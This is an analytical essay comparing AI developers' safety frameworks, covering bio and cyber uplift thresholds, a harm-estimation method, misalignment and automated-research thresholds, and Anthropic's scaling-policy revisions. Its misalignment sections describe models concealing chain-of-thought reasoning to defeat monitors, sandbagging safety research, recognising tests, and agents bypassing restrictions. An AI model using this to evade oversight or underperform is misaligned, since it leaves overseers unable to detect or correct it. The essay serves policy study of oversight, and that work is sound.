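| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | CB-2: significant help for stronger groups towards a disaster far worse than COVID-19 | None | None |
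| Meta, 2026 | Substantial contribution to known, medium-impact weapons in the hands of less skilled people | Substantial contribution to high-impact or new weapons made by skilled groups | Substantial contribution to severe attacks, the exploitation of unknown flaws, or fraud on a large scale | A world without general-purpose or frontier AI |

The lower biological thresholds are the most alike, but they differ in how skilled the person being helped is. OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background in a relevant subject. The older edition of Anthropic's policy gave the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. G42's threshold refers to a person with only introductory biology. Microsoft rates a model high if it gives someone of medium skill meaningful uplift with a known weapon, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers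 for someone of low skill. A model that could guide a biology graduate but not a first-year student might therefore be over OpenAI's threshold and under G42's.

The upper thresholds have less in common. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that does the laboratory work through connected equipment, without an expert. Anthropic's CB-2 is defined by the help a model gives people, so its wording fits a fully automated laboratory less well. Google DeepMind has only one Critical Capability Level for these weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less than severe harm. These add a step below Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have an extra step above it.

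### Measured against what?

All of these thresholds depend on what a model is compared with. Suppose a novice has a 2 per cent chance of completing some laboratory task with the tools of 2021, a 10 per cent chance with the AI models already on the market, and a 12 per cent chance with a new one. The new model makes success six times as likely as it was with the 2021 tools, but adds two percentage points to the chance with existing models. Two companies with identical test results could therefore disagree about whether the new model provides meaningful help.

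A reasonable argument for including existing models in the baseline is that the comparison then measures what a release would change. If novices can already get the help elsewhere, withholding one more model prevents little. But ten releases that each improve a novice's chances by a fifth would together multiply them by about six, although no single release would look significant. The argument also holds only if the existing help is equally available. If a rival's model refuses most dangerous requests, its existence does little to justify releasing one that anybody can download and alter.

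OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids the small-steps problem, but it becomes harder to use over time because researchers who want a proper control group have to keep its members away from AI systems that are now built into ordinary search engines. Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, has the same practical difficulty but makes a slightly different comparison. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI, that helps a novice in Google DeepMind's baseline but not one limited to the tools of 2021.

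Meta changed its baseline between its two editions, though not completely. In 2025 an outcome counted as new if people could not achieve it with existing tools and resources. In 2026 Meta added "without access to general-purpose AI", and its cyber scenarios now compare the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. But its definition of an uplift study still gives the control group existing AI models. A study that follows this definition could therefore find little uplift from a model that substantially contributes to a scenario when measured against the baseline without general-purpose AI.

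### Putting the thresholds on one scale

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate the wording of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into a common unit. For weapons and cyberattacks they chose expected harm, the average amount of harm to expect in a year. They divide attacks into pathways, such as ransomware attacks on small companies, and make the same calculation for each one:

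expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

An analyst does this once for a world without AI and again for a world with the model. The difference is the harm the model adds on that pathway, and the sum of the differences is the harm it adds overall. The analyst multiplies this total by a factor for the form of release. Anterola and colleagues set the factor at 1 for a public API, which lets anyone use the model through the company's servers, and below 1 for restricted access. For open weights it can be above 1, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

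The figures in this example are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Pathway | Without the model | With the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 1,000,000 attempts × 1% × $10,000 = $100 million | 1,500,000 attempts × 1.2% × $10,000 = $180 million | $80 million |
| Ransomware | 1,000 attempts × 5% × $4 million = $200 million | 1,200 attempts × 10% × $4 million = $480 million | $280 million |

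With a public API, the model adds $360 million of harm a year. It would add $36 million if access were limited to vetted customers, with a factor of 0.1, and $720 million if it were released as open weights, with a factor of 2. Under a limit of $100 million, the company could sell the model to vetted customers but could not offer it through a public API or release its weights. The model's capability is the same in all three cases, so a threshold based on capability alone cannot determine whether a release is acceptable.

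When an attack has to pass several stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. A ransomware gang has to get into a network, move through it and reach the valuable data, and failure at any stage ends the attack. If it has an 80 per cent chance at each stage, it succeeds about half the time. Having more than one way to complete a stage raises the chance of success. If a phishing email works 30 per cent of the time and a software flaw works 20 per cent of the time, a gang that can try both gets in 44 per cent of the time, assuming the two are independent.

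#### The result for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to the capability of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. They compared this with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because the law refers to damage from a single incident and they were adding up a year of incidents, most of them small.

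They concluded that public access to the most advanced models, even with strong ordinary safeguards, was above the acceptable range. Only internal company use was clearly below it. Access for vetted customers might be acceptable, but to stay under $1 billion it would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what a public API allows. Nobody has shown that an existing access programme achieves this. An auditor would need to know, among other things, how often false identities get through, how often jailbreaks succeed and how well the company protects the weights.

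The dollar figures deserve little confidence. Anterola and colleagues chose the values for attack volumes, success rates and forms of release themselves, and they say they have no citations for the release values. They also leave out the benefits to defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws. About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from phishing, common malware and similar crimes, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders cancelled out all of that harm, the model would still add about $18 billion. Large errors don't reverse the conclusion about public access, because the result is so far above $1 billion, but the conclusion about vetted customers is much more sensitive to the assumptions.

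Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed minimum threshold on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, rather than on a dollar amount. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of trials announced beforehand. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of its ten attempts, GPT-5.5 in two of ten, and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

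The proposal's safeguard against relying on a single lucky run doesn't work as intended. The rule requires the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, but with the chosen interval, this is the same as requiring at least one success. For example, one completed attack in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. A stricter version would need a minimum rate.

Even so, the test shows how much the wording matters. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity and introduced safeguards and a trusted access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated network, and Anterola and colleagues judged that it met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so none of its commitments took effect.

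Based on the translation, Anterola and colleagues also think that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum at that level looks feasible. They found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at the other two companies.

#### Why there is no number for biology

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues did not calculate a result. They assigned no values to the number of attempted attacks or the harm from a successful one, and they judged the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold. Cybercrime, by contrast, happens every day, and surveys give at least a rough idea of its scale.

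The chance of success is the term AI affects most directly, and it is also hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: choosing an agent, acquiring it, enhancing it, preparing it as a weapon, delivering it, and evading detection. A language model helps most with choosing an agent and with the parts of enhancement that depend on information. Most existing tests measure those parts. There are no agreed AI tests for preparation and delivery, where the consequences may be greatest.

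This can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, a model that doubles the chance at the planning stage can at most double the overall chance. If a practical stage still succeeds only one time in a hundred, the overall chance stays below 1 per cent. But some stages offer several routes. A group might order synthetic DNA, take a sample from a patient or isolate an agent from the environment. If each of three independent routes has a 10 per cent chance of success, a group that can try them all has a 27 per cent chance of completing that stage. An analyst who counted only one route would greatly underestimate the risk.

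The three companies' lower biological thresholds all concern help for people with modest expertise or resources, so they look easy to harmonise. Anterola and colleagues choose not to rely on this similarity. The shared wording is vague, which makes it a weaker form of agreement than a shared measurement would be, and no such measurement exists yet for biology.

### Three models in autumn 2026

The latest classifications show how hard these differences make it to compare models. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, as past CB-1 but not past CB-2. In the summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" its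 first critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. "Unmitigated" means before Google DeepMind adds safeguards.

Opus 5.5 has no cyber label only because Anthropic has no cyber threshold for it to cross, and it completed most of its simulated operations once the company relaxed the safeguards. Ranking it third for cyber danger, after Astra and Argon, would therefore be a mistake.

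The order of Astra and Argon is more plausible. If Google DeepMind's threshold corresponds roughly to OpenAI's High, then Argon may be approaching a level that OpenAI's models passed months ago, while Astra has reached the level above that. But Google DeepMind has no second cyber level, so it could not label a model as capable as Astra any higher than "Cyber Uplift Level 1". Also, when evaluators cannot rule out that a model is approaching a threshold, they are expressing their own uncertainty, and the model's abilities could fall anywhere in a wide range. Running both models on the same simulated network with the same computing budget would provide far better evidence than the two labels.

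The biological classifications are a little easier to compare, because the lower thresholds resemble each other. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed, Google DeepMind cannot rule out that Argon is near its own, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in April. Three companies with different tests have stopped assuming that their best models are safely below this level. That is meaningful, but it doesn't prove that the models could take a novice all the way to a weapon. OpenAI said of GPT-5 that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold, and treated it as High as a precaution. Anthropic's first decision that a model had crossed CB-1, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, was also provisional and precautionary. Each classification depends on both the model's ability and the company's willingness to act without proof, and an outsider can't easily separate the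 two.

Comparisons between models from one developer are safer. OpenAI used the same edition of its framework when it rated GPT-5.5 High in April and Astra Critical in September, so the change is good evidence that cyber capabilities rose. Google DeepMind likewise reports a significant step up from earlier Gemini models in the dangerous capabilities it tracks. In November 2025 it had found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach its first level for these weapons, but the model may have been close, so the reported step up is better evidence of progress than the change in label.

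Even within one company, evaluators may not apply a threshold as published. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical report released with the model in April 2026. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident about whether a model passed CB-1. It also wrote that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to the expert groups described in CB-2, if the wording was taken at face value. Anthropic considered that reading too literal and unrelated to the dangers the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text. It concluded that Opus 4.7 had not passed CB-2, whereas an outside auditor applying the text as written would have concluded that it had.

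## How misaligned models and automated AI research are covered: Google DeepMind's levels and the others

Thresholds for biological weapons concern uplift, or what a person could do with a model's help. Developers cannot measure misalignment this way, because the danger lies in the model's own aims and needs no malicious user. The companies differ on what to measure instead, and they have no agreed definition of loss of control, the result they fear most. The term appears in SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and several companies' frameworks. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, writes in *All Governances Papers* that policymakers have no shared understanding of what it means in practice.

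### Google DeepMind's changing levels

Google DeepMind has changed its approach to misalignment in every new version of its framework. Version 1.0 had no misalignment domain. Its closest domain, autonomy, covered what a model can do without human direction but not whose aims it pursues.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. It also added two Instrumental Reasoning Levels. Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would help reach a goal. A model can't do much useful work without it, but a model that plans well may also work out that its overseers could keep it from reaching its goal.

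Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and kept the two levels under the broader heading of misalignment. Google DeepMind defined them by a model's situational awareness, which is its ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, and its stealth, which is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches Level 2 when the company still can't rule this out even while monitoring what the model writes, including its working notes.

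For Level 1, Google DeepMind suggested an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. The company said it might use such a monitor on high-stakes internal work. It offered no safeguard for Level 2 and wrote only that it was researching the problem.

None of this was binding, so a model could have reached Level 2 without Google DeepMind breaking any rule in that part of the framework. The company called the levels illustrative, set no criteria for accepting the risk and recommended no level of security for the model's weights. It also left misalignment out of its count of risk domains because the approach was exploratory.

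In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google DeepMind merged misalignment and machine-learning research into a single domain. It kept the definition of Level 1 almost word for word but renamed it the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. This puts the level in a lower category, since tracked levels are for significant harm and Critical Capability Levels, as the old levels were called, are for severe harm. However, reaching the level now has consequences, which it did not before.

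Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the misalignment risk that remains after safeguards. It may consider the model's inclinations, the model's capabilities and the company's defences. The assessments also cover high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. If the company finds the internal risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

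Before releasing such a model, or putting it to high-risk use internally, Google DeepMind has to judge the remaining risk acceptable. It can do so by showing that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or by concluding that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. It doesn't have to make this judgment to continue developing the model. It also doesn't have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, which it must do for a model at a critical level.

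Google DeepMind now places severe misalignment risk under its critical levels for AI research, and Level 2 has disappeared. The company's list of changes mentions the merger but not the loss of Level 2. There are good reasons to link misalignment with AI research. The company had already argued in version 3.0 that a model able to speed up AI research may also be better at undermining human control, and that its developer has an incentive to use it more widely. A model that does much of a company's research also has many chances to interfere with later models.

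But a model could become very good at concealing its reasoning without speeding up AI research at all. Such a model would have reached Level 2 under version 3.0 as written, but under version 3.1 it would stay at the tracked level, however good at concealment it became.

### What Google DeepMind found in Argon

In the summary of its October 2026 report, which Mowshowitz quotes, Google DeepMind wrote that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, before safeguards, was approaching the new stealth and situational awareness level. The level is itself defined by what the company cannot rule out, so the finding means that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that Argon is close to the point where the company could no longer rule out a serious loss of control. This is weak evidence about what Argon can do, but it is a sensible reason for caution, because developers should not assume a model is safe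 when it might be good at hiding its abilities.

The company responded with a platform for monitoring AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools. Monitors check the agents' chain of thought and actions, and alert a response team. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that the aim is to be able to stop the model when necessary.

Google DeepMind also assessed three things that its earlier reports did not include: how far AI has automated machine-learning research inside the company, the overall risk of losing control of its models, and the models' inclinations. The assessment of inclinations covers cheating, overreach, and specification gaming, in which a model meets a task's literal requirements but defeats its purpose.

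The company describes the assessments of automation and control as holistic, meaning that its staff weigh many kinds of evidence and reach a judgement, with no pass mark. Mowshowitz thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture that follows the spirit of its rules, but fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the three leading developers' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

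Much of Google DeepMind's confidence depends on being able to read the chain of thought, so the company avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal for Argon. A model rewarded for satisfying the monitor might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. Mowshowitz reads the report as showing that Argon's reasoning is legible by default, but that the model can often defeat the monitoring when it has an incentive to, though doing so worsens its performance on hard tasks.

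If Argon has to write out its reasoning to do something difficult, a monitor has its best chance of catching the most ambitious kinds of misbehaviour. Still, this is the problem Level 2 described. The September 2025 edition at least gave the problem its own level, although that level was only illustrative and didn't require Google DeepMind to do anything, whereas the current edition has no such level.

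### The other developers' provisions

OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment. It puts sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards in its Research Categories, and only its cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. Its framework would therefore not require those safeguards for a model that often deceived its overseers but was mediocre at hacking.

The idea behind this is reasonable. A model with bad aims can do severe harm only if it also has dangerous abilities, and hacking is an obvious way out of a company's control. xAI argues similarly in its *Grok 4 model card* (2025) that, for example, a rogue AI would need to be able to manipulate people and hack systems to copy its own weights out of the company.

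However, a model that already works inside the company may not need to break into anything. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) lists "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research among its routes to catastrophe. The model would do slightly worse work than it could on many safety projects, leaving the company with weaker defences against later models. Hacking ability is a poor guide to this danger, so it is useful that Anthropic's threat model differs from OpenAI's and includes something OpenAI's cyber trigger was not designed to catch.

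For now, the gap in OpenAI's framework is smaller in practice than the text suggests, because GPT-5.5 and Astra have both crossed the cybersecurity threshold that triggers the misalignment safeguards. Those safeguards would still not apply to a specialised research model with weak hacking skills.

#### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings but no single test for it. Instead, the company argues in its risk reports that the danger is low. In the pilot report, for example, it claims that its model is weak at deception on complex tasks and lacks consistent dangerous goals. The company also relies on monitoring and related safeguards.

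Anthropic supports the claim about deception with three kinds of test. In the SHADE-Arena tasks, a model tries to do something forbidden alongside its ordinary work while another model watches. The second kind tests whether the model can deliberately underperform on research without being noticed, and the third measures how well it can plan ways to subvert oversight. Anthropic says it is not highly confident that these tests revealed everything the model could do.

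For the claim about goals, Anthropic ran an alignment audit, a search for signs that the model has aims it should not have. It also tested its methods on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. An audit that can't find a planted flaw offers no reassurance when it finds nothing in an ordinary model. Anthropic then considered other reasons to doubt its findings, such as the possibility that test material had leaked into the training data or that training had rewarded the model for cheating.

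This is more informative than a score because a reader can see which claim the conclusion depends on and dispute it. But it is also harder to compare, since another company could write a similarly structured report about a more dangerous model, and an outsider would have to read both closely to notice the difference.

#### xAI's scores and Meta's addition

xAI comes closest to a numerical rule. In the edition of its framework that METR compared, it will accept a model for release if the model is dishonest in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone can understand this rule, and anyone with access to the model can check it. But a model could lie in 49 per cent of such cases and pass. Honesty under pressure is also only one part of what keeps a model under control.

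xAI measures a wider range of behaviour than this in its model cards. The Grok 4 card covers abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, which can serve both good and harmful purposes. A month later, xAI concluded in its *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) that the model presented a "low risk for malicious use and loss of control". That conclusion relied partly on a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's request. A system prompt can improve the behaviour of a model that follows instructions, but it offers much less protection against a misaligned model that pursues other aims.

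xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) has a separate section on loss of control, but one of the figures under malicious use also bears on the subject. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded 33 per cent of the time. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. If outsiders can redirect an agent in a third of such attacks, its operator does not fully control it, even if the model has no aims of its own.

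Meta added failures of control to its framework in 2026, having omitted them in 2025. This brings it closer to Google DeepMind's concern with oversight. Amazon's framework lists automated AI research but not misalignment, and Microsoft's covers automated AI research under advanced autonomy.

### Could it, or would it?

Most of these provisions measure either whether a model is able to undermine oversight or whether it is inclined to. Google DeepMind's levels measure ability, xAI's honesty score measures inclination, and Anthropic's reports combine the two.

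The argument for measuring ability is that it avoids the difficult question of what a model's aims are. If a model can't get past basic oversight, its developer will catch it even if its aims are bad. Google DeepMind used similar reasoning in 2025 to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Ability also tends to change more slowly than behaviour, which can depend on the wording of a request.

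This argument stops working once models are capable enough. Situational awareness is useful in ordinary work, because developers want agents that understand the systems they are working on. Stealth draws on general skills such as planning and predicting how others will react. A developer that keeps improving its models should therefore expect them to cross the threshold. After that, a test of ability can't distinguish a trustworthy model from a dangerous one, because both are above the threshold. Models may also sandbag, and the better a model is at deception, the less reliable a low score on a deception test is.

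Once a model is able to do serious harm, developers need to know whether it is inclined to. People work every day with colleagues who could seriously harm them, and rely on those colleagues not wanting to. Similarly, a company could keep using a very capable model if it had good evidence that the model would not try to harm the company.

Good evidence of that kind is hard to get, partly because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The suspicion was most common where it most weakens the evidence, such as in tests of whether the model resists shutdown and in tasks with a lot of autonomy.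 A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but the developer can't tell from the transcript alone. Mowshowitz reports that Argon is also much more aware of evaluations than earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results.

Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a company watches a model complete 3,000 test tasks and sees no attempt to evade oversight. It can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it could still make almost 1,000 attempts daily. Most would probably be trivial, but the company would have to catch the ones that weren't. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, and users think of things that testers don't. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that agents bypassed restrictions in October 2026 after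 being told never to give up. Their testers said the agents ran on Argon, but Epoch AI, the organisation the agents targeted, had not verified which model was involved.

Using both designs together is better than using either alone, but their evidence is less independent than it looks. Anthropic's alignment audit is most convincing when the model is bad at deception, because such a model would struggle to hide its aims from the auditors. If a later model becomes good at deception, Anthropic can no longer rely on the argument from weak ability, and it also loses much of its confidence in the audit. The pilot report considers, under both claims, whether deception could have distorted the evidence.

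Google DeepMind has a similar weakness. The better a model is at stealth, the more likely it is to reach the tracked level, and the less the company can trust the evidence of good inclinations that would allow it to release the model anyway. A company in this position has to rely more on monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology draws the same conclusion from Mythos. It wants companies to depend less on tests before release and more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and periodically renewing permission to operate. This seems right to me, although monitoring is also limited if the model can conceal its reasoning.

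### Thresholds for automated AI research

The developers agree more closely about automated AI research, where they can at least measure speed. The table gives the three main developers' thresholds, with Anthropic's wording taken from version 3.2 of its policy.

| Developer | Threshold | What a model has to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration level 1 | Its use has substantially accelerated AI progress | Historical rates |
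| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Google's own research teams |
| OpenAI | High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 |
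| Anthropic | Automated research | Plausibly account for much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress | Progress without significant help from AI |

Some of these thresholds describe what a model can do, and others describe how fast the field or the company is progressing. Speed is the more convincing evidence, since a model that does well on research tests may still make little difference to a real laboratory. But a company can measure acceleration only once it is under way. Anthropic partly avoids this problem because its threshold also applies when the company expects the pace to double. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only after the model has sped up progress.

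Google DeepMind's automation level can give earlier warning, but its cost condition is a weakness. A model that could replace a research team at ten times the team's cost would not qualify, even if the model's cost was falling quickly.

Anthropic's doubling means as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. Doubling researchers' productivity may not achieve this, because a team that writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for the same computers to run its experiments may make hardly any more progress. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used in training and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years of progress in one would mean an 81-fold improvement rather than an 18-fold one.

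Anthropic's comparison with progress "without significant help from AI" is harder to make than OpenAI's comparison with 2024. Until version 3.0, Anthropic used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Now it has to estimate how fast it would progress without its own models, and it has less direct evidence for this as its researchers use them more. It also has to decide whether automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused the change.

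Google DeepMind thinks it can use its own rate of progress as evidence when assessing this danger, because it doesn't expect anyone to work harder than it does at drawing out a model's abilities in AI research. With weapons or cyberattacks, outsiders may work harder at this than the company did. Google DeepMind's argument for the quality of the evidence is good, but outsiders have to rely on figures that only the company has.

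### A common test of the rate of progress

Anterola and colleagues propose a test that outsiders could run. Under this test, a model has crossed the threshold if AI progress has been at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They chose these numbers by comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording, taking OpenAI's "several months" to mean three.

Three months at five times the normal speed and a year at twice the normal speed both put a company 12 months ahead of trend (15 months' worth of progress in three months, and 24 in 12), so the two thresholds describe the same amount of extra progress. OpenAI's threshold requires that progress in less time, and therefore a more capable model, which is why Anterola and colleagues use OpenAI's threshold as a minimum that both companies have in effect already accepted. Google DeepMind's threshold is also compatible with this minimum,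 because the company never defines "substantially accelerating".

The test has three steps:

1. Measure progress. Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It remains useful as long as some of those benchmarks are still difficult.
2. Establish the normal rate of improvement by fitting a line to a company's past scores over a fixed period, such as 2024. The period has to stay fixed, because a baseline that rose with each new model could hide a steady acceleration.
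3. Compare the latest model with an earlier one from the same company. Divide the gain in score by the time between their releases, then divide the result by the normal rate. If the answer is five or more, and the releases are at least three months apart, the company has crossed the threshold.

If a company releases models very frequently, the evaluator goes back to the most recent one that is at least three months older.

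Anterola and colleagues tried this on Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Those scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones, and the team read them off a chart, so they are approximate.

| Comparison | Gain in points | Days | Points per year | Multiple of the normal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the normal rate) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
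| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the relevant comparison is with Opus 4.5. That comparison gives 2.7, well below five, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos did not cross the threshold.

The same figures are less reassuring when compared with Anthropic's own wording. Anthropic gained as many points in 134 days as it had in 357 days during the baseline period, which put it more than seven months ahead of trend. About three more months at that pace would have put it a full year ahead, the amount of extra progress on which the equivalence with OpenAI depends. The proposed test would still not have registered a crossing, because the rate would have remained 2.7 times the baseline. A company could progress at four times the normal rate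 indefinitely without reaching the five times that the test requires. The test works as a minimum for all three companies, but it can fail to detect an acceleration that should cross Anthropic's threshold.

The test can also register a speed-up that none of the companies' thresholds would, because it measures how fast scores rise, whatever the cause. A company that suddenly bought far more computing power might cross the line with little help from its models. Anterola and colleagues suggest also checking whether scores on AI research benchmarks are rising unusually fast. They argue that the cause may not matter much, since rapid progress from any source leaves less time to prepare for weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. That is a good reason to have such a threshold, but the threshold would then apply to fast progress in general and not specifically to automated research.

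The result also depends on release dates. A company could make its rate of improvement look normal by holding back a finished model, and Anterola and colleagues accept that auditors might have to examine models before release. The test is also backward-looking. Mythos could not have contributed to the progress that produced it, so any speedup it brings to Anthropic's research will show up only in later models.

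### The 2026 readings

Google DeepMind gives the clearest recent assessment of automated AI research. In the Argon report, it finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. The company says it cannot rule out approaching some thresholds, but the critical levels for AI research are not among them.

The two findings are compatible, because automating part of a process can have a limited effect on the whole. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. To make it five times as fast, AI would have to cut the total time by four-fifths. A company can therefore automate a lot of coding before its overall progress changes much, and then see larger gains as the remaining human work shrinks. Google DeepMind's finding is good evidence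 about its research in autumn 2026, but a poor basis for predicting how long the company will remain below the threshold.

Anthropic was less certain in February 2026 that its models were still below its own research threshold. The figures for Mythos Preview two months later seem to justify that caution. Progress was more than twice as fast as the baseline rate, but this was measured over less than five months, and the figures do not show how much of the progress came from automation.

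OpenAI's best-known classification of the year, Astra's Critical rating, was for cybersecurity, not self-improvement. OpenAI assesses the two categories separately, so the rating isn't evidence that Astra can carry out AI research without people.

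## What crossing a threshold obliges a developer to do: Anthropic's safety levels and the others

Classifying a model as dangerous changes little unless the developer must then act. Anthropic's first policy had the clearest rule, which required the company to have a fixed set of safeguards ready by the time a model crossed a threshold, or else stop work. Anthropic has since dropped that rule, and the other developers attach conditions to theirs.

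### The levels as first designed

Each of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) included security measures to protect a model's weights and deployment measures to keep users from getting dangerous help. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the October 2024 edition Anthropic held its existing models to ASL-2 and reserved ASL-3 for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop CBRN weapons or doing research autonomously.

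Anthropic's promise to pause, which GovAI describes, applied even if its competitors continued. Such a promise depends on early warning, because a company that tests too late may find that its model has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore tested at set intervals and tried to keep a buffer large enough that a model would not cross the threshold even if its effective computing power, a measure that accounts for better algorithms, grew about sixfold.

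Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses had not made its models much less safe, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its own compliance.

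The next three editions loosened the details. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced lists of specific controls with descriptions of what the controls had to achieve. It also downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint that only prompted further tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, because it had found that dangerous capabilities don't fall neatly into levels.

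Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards with a single jailbreak, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. This is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4. The timing gives outsiders a reason to doubt that Anthropic will hold to its next standard.

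The central promise survived all of these changes and still opened Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

### The rewrite of February 2026

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The table summarises both, using Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

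| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with security around RAND's Level 4 |
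| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' capabilities, inclinations and monitoring | The models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automated research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and stronger internal testing | Neither states, nor company insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

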